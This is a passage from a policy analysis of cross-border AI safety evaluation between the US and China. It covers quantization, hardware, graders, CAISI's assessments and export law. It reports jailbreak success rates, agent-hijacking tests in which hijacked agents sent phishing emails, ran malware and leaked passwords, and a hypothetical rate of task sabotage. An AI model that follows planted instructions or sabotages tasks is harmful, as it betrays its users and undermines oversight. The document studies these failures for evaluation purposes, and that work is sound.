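The pattern of activations associated with refusal stayed almost the same in every quantized version, including those that had stopped refusing, so it was of little use in identifying the dangerous ones. The opening words of refusals were more informative because they became more varied in the dangerous versions. A score based on such changes picked out all nine hidden dangers and one near miss. But Kadadekar tuned the score on the same data, so it would need recalibrating for any other stack.

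*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found a less dramatic pattern in Qwen3-4B, using 300 prompts per test. Converting the model's weights to 4 bits with a simple method raised its compliance with deceptive requests from 42.67% to 53.67%. The same method raised compliance with harmful requests from 14.67% to 19.00%, while AWQ, another conversion method, lowered it to 11.00%. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% margin for a difference is about 8 percentage points on the deception test and 6 on the harmful-request test. Of these changes, only the rise on the deception test exceeds its margin. The 8-bit version stayed within the margin on both tests.

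A model can score higher for harmful compliance without being more dangerous. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the simple 4-bit conversion raised the score from 56.67% to 77.56%, but it also raised the share of answers that were repetitive nonsense from about 3% to 42%. A model that can no longer form a refusal may also be unable to give useful harmful instructions.

### The tested model and the deployed one

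These experiments change the batch or the precision, but none compares chips from different makers. No public study appears to have measured the same model's refusals on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware.

The case for expecting a difference on Ascend is indirect. Each chip handles some number formats better than others, so operators choose formats that suit their chips, such as INT8 on the Ascend 910C. The newer 950 series supports HiF8, which Huawei describes as a proprietary format with close to 16-bit precision. In *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues tested HiF8 and a 4-bit relative, HiF4, and found that HiF4 avoids the collapse in accuracy that 4-bit integers can cause. If a Chinese company serves a model in HiF8, an American evaluator with Nvidia chips would probably test it in another format.

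Operators can also compress a model's working memory (its KV cache), so an evaluator could load the right weights and still test a different configuration from the one customers use. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies how this compression affects refusals by checking, for each prompt, whether the model switches from refusing to complying.

Changing the kernel can change a model's answers even at the same precision. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) swapped one INT8 kernel for another on a single Nvidia chip and kept everything else the same. All 64 answers in the largest comparison changed. The integer sums were exact, so the difference came from how each kernel scaled and rounded them afterwards. In smaller runs, each kernel reproduced its own answers exactly after a restart. An evaluator who repeated the test on one unchanged machine would have seen no variation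 and could have wrongly concluded that the answers didn't depend on the set-up.

The serving engine can matter more than either. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same type of Nvidia chip with six engines. The success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. On ordinary benchmarks, they traced the largest gaps to hidden defaults. One engine, Ollama, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words, even though the researchers had tried to give every engine the same input. Evaluators can correct such defaults once they know about them, but Pape and colleagues found that only 36% of 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and released no code named the engine.

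CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek serves many V4.1 Flash users on Ascend chips. Other companies can download the weights, convert them to 4 bits and serve them on whatever hardware they own. A refusal rate measured on the original weights may be badly wrong for those copies.

How much this gap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Testing an open-weight model at its original precision makes sense for measuring how much it could help an attacker, because quantization tends to reduce ability and an attacker can train the refusals away anyway. Measuring how often a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests requires the precision, kernels and engine that the chatbot runs on.

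### Rare behaviour and bad luck

Two laboratories can also disagree when nothing about the hardware differs. Suppose a model sabotages its task in 0.3% of trials. A single trial passes without incident with probability 0.997, so the probability that 1,000 independent trials all do is

0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05

One laboratory in twenty would therefore see no sabotage. If two laboratories each ran 1,000 trials, one would report sabotage and the other none between 9% and 10% of the time. Long agentic tests are expensive, so 200 trials each may be more realistic. Each laboratory would then have a 55% chance of seeing no sabotage, and their findings would differ about half the time.

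The counts also vary a lot. If two laboratories each run 1,000 trials, there is a 7% chance that one sees the behaviour at most once and the other at least five times. If one had used Huawei chips and the other Nvidia chips, the hardware would look like the obvious explanation for the difference.

Finding no incidents in 1,000 trials only rules out rates above about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. That limit may be too high for a widely used model, since a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 incidents in a million similar situations. Detecting an effect of the chip takes even more trials. If moving to another chip doubled the rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, the laboratories would need about 7,800 trials on each chip to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

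These figures assume independent trials. Running one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding on the same set-up mostly produces the same answer, so the trials need different prompts or random sampling.

### When another model marks the answers

Models that grade answers disagree more than their overall scores suggest. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, with a DeepSeek-based grader on the same 400 answers. The two agreed on 361 of them, or about 90%. Llama Guard marked 62 answers as unsafe and the other grader marked 49, but they had only 36 of these in common.

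Averages over many tests depend less on the choice of grader. *aiXamine* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between the overall scores that two general-purpose graders gave on a large set of safety tests. This is good evidence that the graders would rank models in much the same order, but weaker evidence that they would give similar scores, because two graders can correlate perfectly even if one always scores models ten points lower.

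Whether a finding holds under a different grader also depends on how large it is. In the quantization study, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade 11,470 answers. Its grades matched the original grader's on 89.9% of them, and all ten suspicious combinations remained suspicious. But in some cases a simple search for refusal phrases gave very different results from the grader. For one version of Mistral 7B the gap was 65 points, about as large as the worst effect of quantization in the study.

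Grading errors distort results most when the behaviour being measured is rare. If Llama Guard's labels are correct, the DeepSeek-based grader wrongly marked 3.85% of safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, 1,000 trials containing three real incidents would also produce about 38 false alarms. A person would have to read the flagged answers to work out how often the behaviour occurred, and might still miss incidents that the grader had marked as safe.

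The grader's own chip and precision could also affect a safety finding. Yu's safety judge, for example, ran on Ascend in W8A8, so rounding or a software fault could have changed its verdicts even though the models it marked ran elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) has each grader mark every item three times under identical conditions to measure its ordinary variation. Researchers could start by doing the same, then run the grader on a second chip to see whether its verdicts change more than they normally do.

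Laboratories may also use different graders because they can't get the same one. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* compared DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend with the official service. For three tests, it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, where official evaluations had reportedly used versions of GPT-4. It left out two other tests because they relied on GPT-4. Using Qwen to grade both sides kept the comparison fair but made the scores harder to compare with those DeepSeek had published.

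If two laboratories save the full text of the model's answers, they can separate the grader's effect from the model's without running the model again. They have one grader, on one machine, mark both sets of answers. If most of the gap between their results disappears, the original graders probably caused it.

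## How do American and Chinese evaluators test each other's models?

The US government tests Chinese models by downloading their weights and running them on Nvidia chips. Chinese evaluators can't do that with the leading American models, whose weights are private. They have to send questions to these models over the internet, often through companies that don't accept Chinese customers.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

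On 1 May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI first checked its Nvidia set-up by comparing its GPQA-Diamond result with DeepSeek's own score. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning.

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract reasoning puzzles, and FrontierScience covers hard science questions. The last three tests in the table are mathematics competitions. Scores are percentages, and the last column is in percentage points.

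| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | −17 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | −5 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | −1 |
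| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | +2 |

V4's hacking score is partly an estimate. CAISI tested V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to predict its results on the rest.

CAISI uses the same statistical model to combine all the results into one number. The method, *item response theory*, comes from human exams. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and works out from everyone's answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

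p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities.

CAISI stretches the ability scale so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a gap of 460 points, which gives

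3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

So GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If V4 solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should manage about 58%. (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, equates 400 points with ten times the odds. That is slightly steeper and would make the ratio about 14.)

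A single ability score describes these two models poorly, because they tied on PUMaC but were 39 points apart on hacking. The hacking scores are more useful than the total for judging the risk of cyberattacks, and by July CAISI was fitting a separate scale for hacking.

To estimate V4's lag in months, CAISI used results from 16 benchmarks to plot 35 models by ability and release date, then fitted trend lines to the leading models. The much-quoted eight-month lag comes from V4 performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out roughly eight months earlier.

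### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

The results in DeepSeek's technical report suggested that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI disagreed, but it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, so a broken test set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of benchmarks explains it much better. CAISI names three benchmarks on which V4 did worse and which DeepSeek's report did not feature: hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. In CAISI's figures, V4 averaged about 16 points behind Opus 4.6 on those three and 0.7 points ahead on the other six.

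DeepSeek may have picked tests that its model does well on. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, so it could not have dropped any after seeing the results. It could still have chosen tests that happened to favor American models, but it is reasonable for a government evaluator to care about hacking and unfamiliar programming tasks.

CAISI also keeps some tests private, because a public test's questions, or close copies of them, may have been in a model's training data. PortBench is not public, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks CAISI used. But keeping tests private also prevents DeepSeek from checking the questions for mistakes or finding out whether a different prompt would have helped. When CAISI later tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommended.

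But secrecy can't explain the whole gap. V4 also lagged on the hacking challenges, which come from an existing training platform at Arizona State University and make up a benchmark that CAISI describes as public. V4 may be worse at long, unfamiliar tasks than at exam questions.

CAISI's cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. With only one reference model, a different filter could have changed the result. The comparison also counts only tasks that both models solved, so it omits the cost of failed attempts. These problems don't affect the capability scores, but they matter because price helps determine how many people use a model.

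### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three older DeepSeek models with four American ones. Part of it tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

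Rounding on another chip could hardly have produced differences that large. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said American AI dominates. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the test was part of a national competition from the start. Chinese developers have an obvious reason to distrust a test introduced this way, even if the results are accurate.

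CAISI's July assessment covers GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used the 8-bit (FP8) version rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to serve its own users in FP8. They then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests, partly to check that the lower precision had not seriously reduced the model's performance.

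GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to the model took more attempts than against other Chinese open-weight models, but fewer than against American closed models.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how CAISI framed them, so testing only openly malicious requests would have made the model seem much harder to misuse. It refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests CAISI wrote, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, without mentioning a malicious purpose.

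CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. They said they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser component, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points on this test means little.

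The same testers had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result is evidence that K3 can break into small, badly protected systems, but weaker evidence about well-run ones.

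Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

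Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge. But anyone with the hardware can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of the experiment, and others have run their own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

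Independent estimates of the lag are also fairly close to CAISI's. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that GLM-5.2 performs like an American model four months older on narrow hacking tasks and one seven months older on other hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. These estimates cover only hacking, while CAISI's eight-month estimate covered all five fields, so the figures need not match exactly.

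### Chinese tests of American models

Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing, runs the broadest Chinese effort to test foreign models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, from late 2025, in which only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 out of 100 on every test of safeguards and a fifth of all models fell below 60. The group launched a second version in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

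A Chinese evaluator and the US government both found that the leading American models refuse dangerous requests more reliably than Chinese ones. The two evaluators used different questions and had different loyalties, so the finding is more believable than if it came from either test alone.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, evaluates frontier models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The lab and Concordia wrote a framework that sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means a developer should stop.

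The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, mainly serves Chinese companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), it invited them to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. *AI Safety in China #24* notes that CAICT has also published a full set of results on the security of coding models. A scheme that relies on registration is of little use for testing the models of American companies that don't operate in China.

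Chinese evaluators need an account to test a closed American model, and the developers have made accounts hard to get. OpenAI blocked access to its API from mainland China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. Some evaluators may get access through a partner or reseller abroad, but then they have to trust that the reseller is sending their questions to the model they paid for.

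Governments can restrict access too. Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in June to limit foreign access to its most advanced models. Some models were never open to ordinary customers. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to selected defenders.

The dispute over distillation makes these problems worse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. A safety evaluation looks suspicious to a company watching for extraction, because one account sends thousands of systematic questions and saves every answer. Chinese researchers told The Information that such accounts get weaker answers. If so, a Chinese evaluator could underestimate an American model without knowing it. A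 developer willing to trust the evaluator could solve this by registering the evaluator's account.

### What open weights allow

A Chinese evaluator with a working account would still be testing a different version of an American model from the one CAISI tests. When CAISI measured the hacking ability of American models, it used versions with the developers' outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have those filters on. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer gave testers, including CAISI and UK AISI, access to an interface with safety filters disabled, and that the longest test before release lasted two to three weeks.

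| | American evaluator, open Chinese model | Chinese evaluator, closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Downloaded weights | Text, through an account the developer can refuse |
| Outer safety filters | None, unless the evaluator adds them | On |
| Chips | The evaluator's, if the code runs on them | The developer's |
| Fine-tuning and white-box tests | Possible | Only if the developer offers them |
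| Repeating the test later | Possible, because the weights don't change | Only while the developer keeps the model available |
| Match with what customers use | Uncertain | Good, if the account gets normal service |

The Chinese evaluator has the advantage in the last row. It tests the product that people use, so it can measure an American chatbot's safeguards reasonably well, but it will tend to underestimate the model's dangerous abilities. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench. The Chinese government can't verify either figure with an ordinary account, so it has to trust a US agency's results.

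CAISI hasn't run every test that open weights allow. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it didn't test any version with the trained refusals removed, although it acknowledges that attackers can remove them. This may not have mattered for hacking, because the model never refused the exploit tasks. It could matter for biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some requests.

CAISI also compared safeguards under different conditions. It tested American closed models with their outer filters on, as the public gets them, and Chinese models as weights alone, as someone would run them at home. The results fairly reflect what an attacker can get, but they are less informative about Z.ai's own website, which could have its own filters. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

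The asymmetry comes from which developers release their models' weights, and only indirectly from nationality. A Chinese laboratory can download OpenAI's gpt-oss and fine-tune it as freely as CAISI can fine-tune GLM-5.2. If Z.ai or Moonshot stopped releasing weights, CAISI would face most of the same obstacles as Concordia.

### Why many Chinese developers publish no safety results

Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a September Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the past year. She credits the count to Concordia and cites its annual report on AI safety in China earlier in the column. The count very probably comes from the report's 2026 edition, which was published in the middle of the year.

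A company counts as reporting if it published any safety result, even a single result for one of its many releases, so the share of *models* with published results could be well below half. The count also covers only published results, and a company could have tested its models thoroughly without publishing what it found.

One explanation is that Chinese companies lack the chips. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations around China's main AI conference, several people argued that US restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. These people also want the restrictions lifted, so they have an interest in making this argument, though it may still be correct.

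A rough calculation suggests that the tests take little computing power. CAISI's hacking benchmark has 285 tasks, each limited to a million weighted tokens. The weighting counts output in full and repeated input at only 2%, so a task can use at most 50 million actual tokens, and the whole benchmark at most about 14 billion. Cunningham estimated that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could process at least 11 trillion tokens a day, mostly with its smaller model. At that rate the benchmark would take less than two minutes. A larger model would be slower, and a small company has far fewer chips, but the tests would still need very little computing power compared with serving customers.

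Fine-tuning a very large model to bring out dangerous abilities takes many chips. The Shenzhen team needed about a thousand Ascend chips for this kind of training. A chip shortage could well explain why a company skips it, but can't explain why a company publishes no safety results at all.

Companies' published results support the same conclusion. Z.ai released coding results for GLM-5.2, but none for hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Running a coding agent through long tasks also takes a lot of computing power, so Z.ai evidently had some available for evaluation but used it for other tests, or at least published only those. Five of the ten developers reported some results under the same export controls. According to Thorbecke, Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, when chips were not plentiful.

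Weak incentives seem a better explanation. The Asia Society's delegation found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of following rules, and that regulators care mostly about political and other forbidden content. A company in that position will test whether its chatbot says things the state objects to, but has little reason to publish how well the chatbot can hack. CAICT's certificates may also substitute for a company's own report.

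Fear of American sanctions could also discourage Chinese companies from publishing safety results, since a high hacking score would help anyone in Washington who wants tighter controls. Yet Z.ai publicly announced that GLM-5.3 was dangerously good at hacking. Comparing companies would be a better test of these explanations. If chips were the main constraint, the Chinese companies with the most chips should publish the most safety results.

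### What the American route depends on

CAISI can only test a model this way after the developer releases the weights, when anyone else can download them too. CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. It published its GLM-5.3 report about three weeks after the release of the weights. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so CAISI can use these reports to warn defenders but not to prevent a dangerous model's release. CAISI sometimes tests American developers' models before release.

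Evaluators can test a model before its weights are released, as they did with Kimi K3, but that assessment covered less. The testers had only one benchmark for estimating K3's overall hacking ability, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

The model also has to run on Nvidia chips, as the Chinese models CAISI has tested so far do. If a developer released a model with code only for Ascend chips, porting a new type of attention to Nvidia could take weeks. By then, attackers who need only a rough, slow version might already be using the model.

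Finally, the version that CAISI tests has to behave like the one people use. CAISI sensibly ran GLM-5.2 in FP8 to try to match the version Z.ai serves, but it inferred that Z.ai uses FP8 from a listing on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models. The match is even less certain for DeepSeek's models, because for many users they run on Ascend chips.

Even when evaluators test the right weights, the model can behave differently for users the test doesn't cover. In late 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with only 7% in English. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this agreement. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, and the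 K2 result is a mild, documented example.

CAISI could check the deployed version of a model fairly cheaply by sending a few hundred prompts to both its own copy and the developer's public service, then comparing the answers. It didn't query the Chinese services in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Such queries call for care because the company sees every prompt sent to its server, so CAISI would have to use public questions, or private ones it was willing to reveal.

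## Can the two countries share evaluation software, test sets and standards?

Test questions that have to stay private are hard to share. Evaluation software is much easier to share, because evaluators in both countries publish theirs. Standards can probably be shared only in part, because the two governments agree about some dangers but disagree about political content.

### Four harnesses

Besides Inspect and AISBench, the main harnesses are OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and FlagEval, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All four are open source. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says the British institute made Inspect open source to build trust and encourage wide participation.

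| Harness | Licence | How it reaches a model | Safety tests | Use across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | Developers' web services, or local models through vLLM and others | Hacking, weapons knowledge, harmful agent tasks, deception | CAISI tests Chinese models with it |
| OpenCompass | Apache 2.0 | Web endpoint or local weights | Mostly toxicity, bias and truthfulness | Includes many American benchmarks |
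| FlagEval | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Web endpoint or local weights | Questions on safety and values | Ranks American models beside Chinese ones |
| AISBench | Apache 2.0 | Mainly a web endpoint | Few; mostly tests of ability | Has guides for both Nvidia and Ascend |

The Chinese tools already borrow a lot from American ones. AISBench credits simple-evals, a small OpenAI library, for some of its datasets and prompts. A Huawei Cloud guide (2025) describes a tool that runs MMLU, GPQA and other American benchmarks and uses OpenAI's interface by default.

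Chinese evaluators face no technical barrier to using Inspect either. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), the package page for a May release, lists it as independent of the operating system. It is probably the best of the four for agentic tests. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the harness's documentation, describes sandboxes for running a model's code, rules for approving its actions, and a mode in which a human attempts the same task for comparison.

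### What AISBench leaves to the Ascend machine

AISBench comes from the Ascend ecosystem, but it connects to the model over a network. In its guide to reproducing DeepSeek-R1's mathematics scores, users install the harness outside the container that runs the model, then enter the server's IP address and port number. The harness's settings cover the prompt, temperature and answer length, but not the chip. An evaluator could use the same settings files with an Nvidia server by changing the address.

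The chip-specific work is done on the two machines behind that address. The user converts the weights from BF16 to W8A8 with a Huawei tool, then writes a "rank table", a file that lists the network address of every Ascend card in both machines. The user also gives the container access to Huawei's drivers and sets more than a dozen environment variables. All of this must be done before the user can start MindIE, Huawei's serving engine.

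Anyone can install the AISBench harness, but users must apply and wait for approval to download the container image with MindIE, the serving software. They can use the open-source vLLM server instead, and vLLM's guide shows how to run AISBench against it on Ascend.

The harness and the server can also have conflicting settings. In the R1 guide, AISBench allows answers of up to 32,768 tokens, but MindIE stops them at 31,232. Few answers will be long enough for this to matter. However, AISBench saves its configuration with the results, while MindIE's limit is in a separate file on the server, so two laboratories that exchange only their harness logs could miss the difference. They should exchange the server's settings too.

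Evaluators in the two countries also need to use the same type of request, because the same question can become a different prompt depending on the interface. According to MindSpore, AISBench supports two of OpenAI's interfaces, one for chat and one for plain text completion. The server normally adds the model's chat template to chat requests, but completion requests reach the model as the harness wrote them.

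### Moving a test to another harness

An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and expected answers, the solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. AISBench's configuration for AIME has almost the same structure, with a reader, an inference section that contains the prompt, and an evaluator. An experienced programmer should be able to translate a question-and-answer test from one to the other very quickly.

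The scorer needs the most care. AISBench's guide uses version 2 of its mathematics evaluator and an extra clean-up step to score AIME, but the default version without the clean-up step to score MATH-500. Someone who copied the questions and the prompt but picked the wrong scorer could score the same answers differently.

Agentic tests are harder to translate because the solver includes the whole agent program. Rewriting that program for another harness could accidentally change the test in many ways. Running Inspect at both laboratories would be simpler, and a Chinese laboratory could connect it to vLLM on Ascend without porting the harness.

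UK AISI has also published Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that includes most of the benchmarks developers commonly report. The institute started it partly because organisations running evaluations lacked shared standards of measurement. Two laboratories that want to run exactly the same public test could sensibly start with this collection.

### Hazardous and secret test sets

Test questions and their answers can be dangerous to publish. To test whether a model can fix a failed attempt to grow a pathogen, an evaluator needs to know the right answer, which would also help an attacker. WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions from 2024, avoids this by asking about knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. This makes it safe to share, but a good score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon.

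Hacking tests have the same problem when they use unpatched flaws. Old, patched flaws are much safer to publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. The same is true of a published answer key.

Evaluators can still describe a test without sharing it. 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports the first results of CAICT's assessment of AI agents that look for software flaws. The assessment has twelve requirements in four areas: variety of targets, task complexity, degree of automation and accuracy of findings. An American evaluator could build a comparable test from requirements like these without seeing CAICT's targets. But CAICT passed a system from the Chinese security company 360 for being good at finding flaws, while CAISI would treat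 the same skill as a possible danger.

Even harmless questions lose value after publication because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Suppose a model would normally get a share *a* of the questions right, but a share *c* of them has leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its score becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If *a* is 40% and *c* is 20%, the model scores 52%, or 12 points too high.

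To check whether a model has already seen test questions, evaluators can write a large set, split it at random, publish half and keep the other half hidden. A model that has seen the public half will do better on it than on the hidden half. With 500 questions in each half, chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than about 6 percentage points, so a 12-point gap would be strong evidence that the model had seen the public half. AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the US-based industry consortium MLCommons, has public practice prompts and hidden ones for the official test. Two countries could share the public half of such a set, but someone would still have to keep the other half secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority.

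### US export law

American law makes publishing a test easier than sending it privately to a Chinese partner. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most published software and technical information, though some encryption software is an exception. Under Section 734.7, software and information are "published" when anyone can get them and pass them on freely, for example from an open website. Inspect and the public benchmarks meet that definition.

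The exemption matters most for organisations on the Entity List, which generally cannot receive American technology without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy, which runs FlagEval, in March 2025. Both may download published American test code, but an American laboratory would probably need a licence to email either of them an unpublished test, even a harmless one.

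For other Chinese recipients, the subject of an unpublished test matters more. Ordinary test code usually needs no licence, but the control list covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxic chemicals, which could include a detailed answer key for a biology test. It also covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which could include a hacking test with a working attack tool.

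The rules also cover some kinds of help. Under section 734.13, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a *deemed export*. This could affect a Chinese researcher visiting an American laboratory, unless the researcher is a permanent resident. Section 744.6 restricts Americans' support for chemical or biological weapons work, or for Chinese military intelligence, even when they supply nothing controlled. A normal safety test supports neither, but the American side would have to check who its partner works for.

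It is less clear whether letting a foreigner *use* a model counts as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cyber Security News reports that the letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence.

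Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented, because the rules normally cover transfers of technology and the order targeted use alone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Under its letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the models no longer need a licence, even for deemed exports. The withdrawal restored foreign users' legal access but didn't settle whether the government had the power to block it. A foreign evaluator who depends on an American company's API could lose access the same way again.

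### Chinese export and security rules

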